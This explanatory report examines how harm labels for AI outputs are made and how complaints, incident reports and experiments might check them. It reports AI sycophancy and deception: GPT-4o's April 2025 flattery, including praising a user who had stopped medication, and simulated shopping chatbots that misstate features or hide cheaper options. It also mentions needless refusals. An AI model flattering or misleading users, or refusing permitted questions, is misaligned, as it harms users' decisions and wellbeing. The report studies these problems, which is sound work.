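# Real-World Outcomes and Incident Reports as Evidence of Harm from AI Outputs

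## Harm labels and the outcomes that could check them

A harm label is a judgment, by a person or an AI model, that something an AI system wrote is harmful or acceptable. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use harm labels to train their models, test them before release and police how people use them afterwards. Whoever assigns the label decides by reading the text, without knowing what it will lead to, and usually nobody finds out later.

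Outcome evidence is information about what happened in the world after an output: a complaint, a hospital record, a lawsuit, an abuse investigation, or an incident report. An incident report is a record in which a journalist, user, company or official blames an AI system for some harm. A forecaster who predicts rain learns the next day whether it rained. If developers got the same feedback on harm labels, they could find and fix the wrong ones. It is unclear how much of that feedback exists, and for which labels.

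### How an output gets its label

Most labels start from a written policy in which a company lists the categories of content it does not want, usually with examples. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes "taxonomies", which are detailed guides to what sensitive conversations about mental health look like and which replies count as good or bad. Such categories then spread well beyond the company that wrote them. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) traces the fourteen risk categories in Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for sorting text into safe and unsafe, to Meta's own usage policy. Academic studies borrow policies too. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had GPT-4o score replies from 1 to 5 with OpenAI's usage policies in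 the prompt, and counted scores of 3 or higher as harmful.

The person who then applies the policy is often an annotator with no special training in the subject. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected 82,256 ratings of chatbot replies on a five-point scale. The scale describes consequences, with a 4 meaning "significant harm with long-lasting consequences". But the annotators had only the replies to judge from, and the prompts came from red teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults. Since no ordinary user was involved, each rating was in effect a prediction of consequences that would never occur.

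Companies bring in experts for harder subjects. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners helped OpenAI with its mental-health work. Some wrote ideal replies, and some rated the replies of different models.

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so much of the labelling is now done by model judges, which are language models instructed to decide whether another model's output is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Of these, 35 used a model judge, 39 used a ready-made classifier and 13 used human annotators, with some papers using several methods. Only five of the 76 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the matter to the evaluating model. In many of these papers, therefore, the researchers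 did not choose the criterion that decided the result.

### What the labels are for

In training, labels determine what a model learns from. Developers filter web text before a model sees it, and later reward or correct the model's replies based on whether they meet the policy. In testing, developers turn labels into scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases where the model's replies and actions stay within the company's policies. The tests also check whether the model refuses harmless requests. According to the card, scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and test sets all change.

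Moderation is the use of harm labels that affects users most directly. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff review the flagged material in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, which in rare cases ends with a call to the police. OpenAI also offers other companies a free service that scores text and images for harm, which they can use to filter content or act against accounts in their own products.

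One taxonomy can serve all of these purposes, but its mistakes may then go unnoticed. If it counts a damaging kind of reply as good, a developer who uses it to both train and grade a model will see an excellent score. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a GPT-5 update reduced replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80% across several mental-health areas. On one set of hard conversations, its automated grader rated the new model 92% compliant and the previous one 27%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o also found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies. Their assessments make this stronger evidence than the automated grades alone, but they too were judging replies, and none of these figures measures whether users fared better or worse.

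### How far labellers agree

One easy check is to give the same items to two labellers and compare their answers. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences from a collection of web text. The students gave the same answer on 85% of the sentences, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.46.

Kappa corrects for luck. Two people who both answer "keep" most of the time will agree often even if neither reads the sentence. If p_o is the agreement actually observed and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each person uses each answer, then

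κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two published figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement on about 72% of the sentences, so the students could exceed chance by at most 28 percentage points. They exceeded it by 13, which gives a kappa of about 0.46 (13/28).

This test was hard because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which automated filters disagreed. It also used web sentences, not chatbot replies. Kappa drops when nearly all items deserve the same label, so kappa and the raw agreement rate are hard to interpret separately. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had a model judge rate the safety of the same replies in six languages. The judge's verdicts matched 98.67% of the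 time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, was only 0.09 because almost every verdict was the same. A similar effect probably explains why kappa was only 0.327 in *MHSafeEval* (2026), even though a human and a model agreed on 86.8% of counselling replies.

Agreement can also be high. Two annotators of Arabic prompts in *SalamahBench* (2026) agreed on 94.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.82. Agreement tends to be lower on borderline material. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which concentrated on prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong, human annotators reached a kappa of 0.55. Experts disagree too. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies, not corrected for chance.

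An experiment by Wan and colleagues shows how a measured harm rate can depend on the evaluator. They attacked two older open models from Meta, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and gave the same replies to eight automated evaluators. Of the 520 replies Llama 3 gave under one of the attacks, a classifier from the HarmBench test suite labeled 1.9% harmful, OpenAI's moderation model labeled 7.7% harmful, and a human reader labeled 5.0% harmful. Llama 3 looked safer than Llama 2 according to the HarmBench classifier and more dangerous according to OpenAI's model, while the human reader saw little difference.

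Across both models, the eight evaluators unanimously judged 918 of 1,040 replies harmless and 10 harmful. They split on the remaining 112, which included most of the replies that the human reader considered harmful (39 of 48).

Model judges still differ when newer models are used. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2 agreed on 83.7% of items, but GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of items as full compliance with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7% that way. The quality of model judges also varies a lot with the material. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges matched a human consensus fairly well (kappas of 0.56 to 0.75) on replies to users with signs of psychosis. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, under deliberate attack, judges were on average only slightly better than chance against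 6,442 human-verified labels.

Better agreement between annotators would not show that their labels are right, because two annotators can make the same mistake. Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator who can tell whether a piece of code works may not know whether a historical claim about an unfamiliar country is false, and may accept it. A second annotator with the same gap in knowledge would agree. To catch that kind of error, somebody has to check evidence outside the text.

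### From an output to a piece of evidence

In an invented case, a man whose blood pressure has come down asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his tablets, and the chatbot tells him he can. Six things have to happen before that reply becomes usable evidence.

1. He reads the reply. He may skim it, or close the window before the part that matters.
2. He acts on it. He may ask a pharmacist first. Or he had already decided to stop, in which case the reply changed nothing.
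3. Harm occurs. He may stop and stay well. He may also have a stroke that he would have had anyway, since strokes have a base rate: they occur with a certain frequency in any population whether or not AI played a part.
4. Someone notices. The hospital doctor sees a stroke and has no particular reason to ask about a chatbot.
5. Someone reports it. The family may feel ashamed, or may not know whom to tell. Under-reporting is the share of real harms that drop out before they become reports. The losses are unlikely to be even, and reporting bias is the name for differences between kinds of harm, victim or product in the chance of a report.
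6. Someone connects the report to the reply. The man may have deleted the conversation, and the AI company may have no way to match a hospital patient to an account.

If the chain breaks at step 1, 2 or 3, the reply hurt nobody, but if it breaks at step 4, 5 or 6, the reply hurt someone and no record shows it. In both cases the company sees only a reply with no report attached, so the absence of complaints is weak support for an "acceptable" label.

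Linkage, the work at step 6, connects a known outcome to the specific outputs that came before it. The man's daughter does this when she finds the conversation on his phone and the sentence about the tablets in it. The lag is the time the whole chain takes, from an output to usable evidence of its consequence. If the stroke comes fourteen months after the reply and the daughter finds the chat two months later, the lag is sixteen months, and the company may well have replaced the model by then.

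There are fewer steps between output and harm with agents, AI systems that send messages, make purchases or delete files by themselves. An agent's output is already an action, so no person has to carry it out. OpenAI therefore tests the actions of GPT-6 Astra as well as its final replies. Someone still has to notice any damage and trace it back to the agent's action.

### What an outcome can do to a label

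Reliable outcome evidence might confirm a harm label. For example, a reviewer may mark a type of reply as harmful, but some replies of that type still reach users, who are then hurt in the way the policy's writers expected. This supports the policy if the injuries exceed the base rate.

An outcome might instead show that a label was wrong. A missed harm is an output labelled acceptable that contributed to harm. For example, a rater passes a reply about a man's tablets because it sounds careful, but the man stops taking them and has a stroke as a result. A false alarm is an output or user labelled harmful or dangerous where no harm would have followed. For example, a novelist asks how a poisoner might escape notice, a classifier flags the account, and the novelist finishes the book. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because it could not otherwise find rare dangerous conversations, and compares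 the problem to screening for a rare disease.

One harmless outcome is not enough to overturn a "harmful" label, because the label is a judgment about risk. A drunk driver who gets home safely has not shown that drunk driving is safe. Some labels were also never predictions. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether the result could cause harm, but their own guideline for the human reader mixed the two. For weapons or hacking, a reply counted as harmful if it supplied steps, even steps that would not work. For fake news, it counted only if harm was plausible. Outcomes cannot refute a label that records only whether a reply supplied steps. They can show that the rule against supplying steps prevents less harm than hoped, but that is evidence about the policy, not about whether the label was correct.

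Real-world outcomes can also reveal kinds of harm that had no label. A classifier can find only what its categories cover. OpenAI's moderation model has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful replies it missed in the experiment by Wan and colleagues answered requests for misinformation. In October 2025 OpenAI added two categories, emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental-health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future models. It looks for such gaps partly through data from real conversations and research with users.

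Outcomes look better suited to this job than to the other two. Complaints and injuries are not limited to the categories in a company's policy, and a single well-documented case can show that a kind of harm exists. Estimating how often a label is wrong requires many cases and a count of those that went unreported.

### Harm from the output, danger from the user

Harm labels describe different things, so the outcomes that could check them also differ. OpenAI tells its reviewers to determine whether flagged activity breaks its policies and whether it indicates that a user may carry out violence. The two answers can differ. If a man describes a plan to attack his workplace, and the chatbot refuses every request and urges him to get help, the user is dangerous but the outputs are fine. In another case, a chatbot might give reckless advice to someone who means no harm.

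If the man attacks, that outcome is evidence about the judgment of him, whether or not any reply contributed. It is evidence about the label for the replies only if they contributed, for instance by helping him plan. Reports of violence after chatbot use often fail to separate these two questions. The two problems also need different remedies, since improving a model's replies does not address the risk from a user who has already made up his mind. The remedy for that risk depends on the referral threshold, the level of risk at which a company reports a user to the police. OpenAI sets its threshold at an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and applies it flexibly because users may not state a target, a means or a time.

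### Outcomes that nobody can see

All of this assumes that the user received the output. An output that the system blocked or refused to give has no outcome to observe. If a chatbot declines to say whether two drugs are safe together, for example, nobody can observe what the user would have done with the answer. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels (the "labels" here are observed outcomes, not harm labels).

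*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, with bail as their main example. A court wants to know which defendants would commit a crime or fail to appear if released, but it can learn this only about those a judge did release. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Begg and Greenes described a related problem in medicine, verification bias, in 1983. Doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients, so estimates of how accurate a diagnosis is are based on an unrepresentative group.

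In the notation of *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), each case i has a true outcome Y*ᵢ and a decision Dᵢ, which is 1 for release (or for granting a loan, or hiring) and 0 otherwise. For a chatbot, Dᵢ = 1 means that the user got the reply. The data include Y*ᵢ only if Dᵢ = 1. The decision-maker's choices determine which outcomes are missing, sometimes for reasons that the data do not record, so the outcomes are not missing at random.

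If a developer blocks every output it labels harmful, outcomes can in principle reveal the harmful outputs it missed, but not which blocked outputs would have been harmless, because users never received those. This problem doesn't arise when outputs are labeled after delivery, as when a reviewer flags a conversation the next day, because the user already has the replies.

One partial solution is to compare decision-makers who differ in strictness. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have held, and what those defendants go on to do is evidence about the strict judge's decisions. Similarly, a permissive chatbot delivers replies that a cautious one refuses, though the two may attract rather different users. Another partial solution is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual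 Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered, and treats the experts' answers as imperfect but clinically meaningful guesses. It takes its framing from Lakkaraju and colleagues and from a 2018 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues. For blocked chatbot replies, this method would require experts to read a text and judge what it might have led to, which is how the harm label was produced.

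## User complaints and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

User complaints tend to reach a company before any other evidence of outcomes does. In April 2025, they helped persuade OpenAI to start withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, four days after the update's release began. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through testing.

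### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. CNN (2025) reported that users soon began posting screenshots of over-the-top praise. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the worst examples. ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". When one user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

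OpenAI monitored usage data and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This was a quick way to reduce the damage, but a system prompt changes a model's behaviour less than retraining does. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

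OpenAI gave no count of complaints and mentioned user feedback as only one of the things it was monitoring, so it is unclear how much the complaints influenced the decision. But the update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the obvious new information by Sunday was the public's reaction.

### How the update passed its tests

To make such an update, OpenAI first tunes a model on ideal replies written by people or other models, then trains it with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

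OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The post-mortem contains no formula, but a simplified one shows how this could happen. Suppose that the total reward for a reply is

R = w_p·r_p + w_t·r_t,

where r_p is the score from the primary signal, r_t is the score from thumbs ratings, and w_p and w_t are their weights. If flattery costs a reply Δp on the first score and gains it Δt on the second, training favours flattery whenever w_t·Δt > w_p·Δp. A developer who raises w_t can cross that line without touching the primary signal.

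OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

A thumbs-up is closer to a label than to outcome evidence. It comes from a real user after delivery, but users usually click right after reading the reply, before they have acted on it. For sycophancy, the rater is also the person being flattered. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement that preceded the post-mortem, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and researchers have found in experiments that immediate approval and later benefit can diverge. Thumbs-down ratings seem more useful because, as OpenAI notes, they usually mean that something went wrong.

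Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested replies to questions about suicide and health. The update also did well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people who had the old version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Four employees told them that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

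In the remaining, informal check, experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels. Some of them thought its behaviour was slightly off. According to the post-mortem, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

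The A/B tests were a poor check for sycophancy because they measured users' approval, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn that approval. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and testing.

### What the complaints corrected

OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, but it had no test that measured sycophancy before a release. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process.

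After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to that process. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. Outsiders could not check much of this at first. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

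OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, describes how the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

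The complaints led to a new harm label, which OpenAI then used for both training and testing. This was a real and fast correction, though the label still comes from reading the model's replies.

The correction did not extend to related problems. The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI deployed in mid-August 2025 had much less measured sycophancy, but it still had a serious weakness on emotional reliance, for which OpenAI had no release test at the time. OpenAI included that version in its October tests for emotional reliance and mental health. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives it 0.507 out of 1 on emotional reliance, against 0.976 for its October replacement. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the score of 0.507 doesn't mean that half of ordinary replies were bad.

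### Why it took only days

Users could see the fault in the text itself. Someone who got lavish praise for a silly business idea could spot the problem at once, without acting on the advice or suffering from it. Most of the chain from output to evidence was therefore unnecessary. Complaints were also easy to link to outputs, because a screenshot contains the output the user is complaining about.

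Many of the people who posted screenshots of GPT-4o's replies were doing what an annotator does, reading a reply and judging it bad. They outnumbered OpenAI's testers and had no stake in the launch. Their posts were good evidence that the "acceptable" label was wrong, but much weaker evidence of how many people the replies had hurt.

ChatGPT also had about 500 million weekly users, so even a small fraction of dissatisfied users could produce many complaints. The change arrived in a single release, so users could compare the new behaviour with what they remembered from the week before, and OpenAI could reverse the change by restoring an older version.

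Sycophancy that had built up gradually was harder to catch. After the public outcry, OpenAI withdrew the most blatantly sycophantic version but restored one that was still sycophantic to a milder degree. The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

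The earliest warning about the milder behaviour came in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The people writing were delighted, not complaining. A user whose delusion a chatbot has confirmed has little reason to complain, and might well press thumbs-up.

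Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not say how many were using the April update, and a crisis during a conversation may have other causes. Reporters took months to uncover cases like these, while OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation material but not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

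### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

People who blame a chatbot for more serious harm than flattery can complain to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. In August 2025, Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* published complaints about ChatGPT obtained through a public records request. The FTC had received 93 in about a year. Some were about subscriptions that were hard to cancel, or fake ChatGPT sites. Others blamed bad instructions from ChatGPT for making a dog sick or burning someone's skin.

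Gizmodo printed eight complaints in full. Six of them allege psychological harm to the user or a relative, including delusions and, in one case, more than 24 hours without sleep for fear of assassination. The other two mainly concern what ChatGPT had "admitted" about itself and an alleged theft of ideas. Gizmodo chose which complaints to print, so the other 85 may include more like the six.

It is hard to estimate a rate from only 93 complaints, and the total clearly doesn't show how many users were in trouble. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so there was roughly one complaint for every 7.5 million users. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at about 560,000 people. Many of those people would have been ill without ChatGPT, so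 comparing that figure with the 93 complaints doesn't measure under-reporting.

The complaints were also difficult to verify. The FTC had removed names and other details to protect privacy, and Gizmodo could not confirm any of the accounts. In one complaint, the filing is described as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that a chatbot may have written some of it. GPT-4-turbo is listed as the model in that complaint, but users can easily be wrong about which model they were using.

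Three of the six complaints about psychological harm describe events before OpenAI released the April update, and people filed two others in June and July, well after the rollback, so the update cannot explain them all. The earliest came in March from a mother in Utah, who reported that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his prescribed medication. She had gone to the FTC after failing to find a contact number for OpenAI. Users began posting screenshots of the same danger about a month later, but her complaint did not become public until August.

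FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports on a separate records request, which produced about 200 unverified complaints against several AI companies. The FTC told FedScoop that it does not respond to each complaint but uses them to direct investigations and warn consumers about trends. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed an investigation of AI companies in the autumn of 2026. The agency gave no details, so it is unclear whether the complaints contributed to the investigation.

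### Protests for the return of GPT-4o

Some of the complaints FedScoop obtained are about the loss of GPT-4o. One user told the FTC that they had been improving with the model's help, and that after its removal they shook uncontrollably, could eat only soup and needed a change of medication.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, without a notice period, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. By 12 August OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying users. Complaints had again changed a product within days, but this time users wanted back a model that bereaved families later named in lawsuits over suicides.

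The protest was intense, but it is unclear how many users it represented. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, about ten per account.

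Such protests are disputed evidence of the model's value. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets them as grief driven by attachment, and cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. On that view, the protests are a symptom of the model's emotional tuning. Wu's data fit this only partly. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, but 28% said no equivalent replacement existed and 29% appealed to users' rights. A post could count under two reasons.

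The same person might have benefited from GPT-4o and also become too dependent on it. Users' posts cannot settle which mattered more, because they record how people felt about losing the model, not how they would have fared without it. People who died, or who quit ChatGPT after a crisis, are also unlikely to be among those asking for it back. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that the replacement, GPT-5, was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, but they were judging the models' replies, which doesn't show how users fared either.

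OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that user feedback had led it to improve the personality of later models. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, according to Wu, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

Complaints can also reveal overcaution. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it said it had reduced needless refusals after users complained that the previous model sometimes declined questions it could have answered safely. A refused answer has no outcome to observe, so complaints are one of the few sources of evidence about whether a refusal was needless. This evidence is weak because a person with a harmless question and a person planning a poisoning may both complain that the chatbot was too cautious.

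## Experiments that rate answers after their consequences are known

Users who gave the April 2025 update of GPT-4o a thumbs-up did not yet know how its advice would turn out. Researchers can instead ask for ratings after the rater has seen the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots trained on each kind of rating. Those trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead customers, and those trained on later ratings did so much less. However, the results were simulated, and the worst was a bad purchase.

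The experiment modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. In RLHF, people choose the better of two replies. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. People usually choose as soon as they have read the replies, so when judging which advice is more helpful, they have to guess how each piece would turn out.

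### Foresight value and hindsight value

The reply itself can distort that guess. If a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a cheap television has the feature they need, the customer expects a good purchase and rates the chatbot highly. Liang and colleagues distinguish the value a person expects after the conversation (foresight value) from the value according to a source that the conversation cannot influence (hindsight value). In slightly simplified notation:

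V_foresight = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(z)

V_hindsight = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P

Here s is the state of the world, such as which televisions have which features, and z is the person's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the average benefit to someone who acts on z when the world is in state s. The formulas differ only in where s comes from. For foresight value, it comes from b(z), the person's own beliefs after the conversation, and for hindsight value, from P, a world model, meaning a simulation that can run without the conversation as input.

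Both formulas contain z because a conversation may properly influence what the person buys, though it should not influence the rater's view of what the television can do. A chatbot trained on foresight value can raise its score by making people too optimistic. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once someone optimises for it.

### How the training works

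Liang and colleagues set up three tasks: advising online shoppers, recommending restaurants and recommending online courses. For each conversation they generated three options, each with a price and eight features, and marked every feature as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot could see all of this, but the customer had to ask. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small, older models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and served as the world model.

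In the shopping task, training went as follows.

1. The chatbot answers the customer's questions about the three products.
2. The simulated customer thinks the conversation over and buys one product or none.
3. The world model produces the outcome. With "partial hindsight", the customer gets limited information, such as whether the purchase met their requirement. With "oracle hindsight", the customer gets all the facts.
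4. The customer compares visits to two shops, each with its own chatbot conversation, and says which service was better.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to write the kind of reply that the customer preferred.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots without step 3. They call this method RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), although a language model supplied all the ratings used in training. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the chatbots on another 1,200 examples.

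### One television purchase

To measure how well customers really did, Liang and colleagues defined a "true utility" U:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing.
- U = −1 if the purchase does not meet the customer's requirement.
- Otherwise, U = (lowest price of any suitable option) / (price paid).

In one example, a customer needs 8K resolution and wants the cheapest television that has it. Television A has 8K and costs $1,860. Television B costs $1,010, and its resolution is unspecified. Television C has 8K and costs $1,438.

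The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. If an unspecified feature counts as missing, the utility U of that purchase is −1. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended C, which has a utility of 1,438/1,438 = 1. Buying A would have given a utility of 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

In the same example, a customer who believes the false claim thinks B is the cheapest suitable television, and so expects a utility of 1,010/1,010 = 1. A customer who hears the truth and buys C also expects 1. Immediate ratings can reflect only these expectations, so a rater has no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, and may prefer the dishonest one because B costs $428 less than C.

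Across the shopping tests, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. Training with partial hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. That is a large improvement, but the result is still modest, since a customer who bought nothing would score 0. These figures come from PPO, a training method that uses a separate reward model. DPO, a simpler method without a reward model, gave the same pattern with a smaller gap. Llama-3-8B also showed the pattern on restaurants and courses.

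Partial hindsight also allowed a different kind of deception. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, priced at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it, for a utility of about 0.81. A customer who learns only that the purchase has adjustable racks will be satisfied, because they never find out about the cheaper machine. This is a version of the selective labels problem, because the outcome of the option the customer didn't take is missing.

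### The test with human customers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each one a shopping scenario with a requirement to meet. Half of them saw replies from a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half saw replies from one trained on partial hindsight. All the replies were written in advance. Participants rated the service right after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is based on this choice.

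| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Customers' immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, though one left them with far more regret, so a company that collected only those ratings would have missed the problem. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the researchers found no significant correlation between customers' initial satisfaction and how well they had actually done.

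The participants were real people making hypothetical purchases, so none of them had to live with a poor choice. They earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work. In a separate check of the simulated customer, the researchers tried ten scenarios, and in each one most people preferred the same shop as the simulation. This supports using a simulated rater for shopping, though ten scenarios is a small number.

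### From televisions to serious harm

For the method to work on serious harm, the world model would have to predict what the advice leads to. This is simple in the shopping task because the product's features are already on a list. For the man who asks a chatbot whether he can stop his blood-pressure tablets, the world model would have to predict whether he has a stroke. Labelling an answer as harmful already requires that kind of prediction. If the world model omits a dangerous interaction between two drugs, it will simulate a healthy patient, and the rater will approve the advice to combine them.

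Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even when the chatbot simulates the outcomes with its own world model, because it gains nothing by distorting them. When they used Llama-2-7B to simulate the outcomes of its own advice, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This is good evidence that simulation can stop a chatbot from getting high ratings just by pleasing its raters, but much weaker evidence that it can prevent mistakes caused by missing knowledge. A model that gives dangerous advice because it lacks some fact will probably simulate the consequences without that fact too.

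Serious harm is also rare. If a kind of reckless advice injures one person in 10,000, a rater who reviewed 10,000 realistic simulations of it would see about one injury. In the rest, the user would be fine and perhaps grateful for a quick answer. Developers could simulate more bad outcomes, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give each one, which again requires judging the risk.

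Delay is a further difficulty. Liang and colleagues add up a person's rewards over time and multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They show that a rater who sees only the first N steps can misjudge the difference between two policies by up to

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards at a single step. The error shrinks as N grows, but how fast depends on γ. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a rater who sees the first 30 days misses 73% of the total weight, and one who sees a full year misses about 2.5%. In the shop the customer learns the result straight after buying, but a stroke may come fourteen months after the advice.

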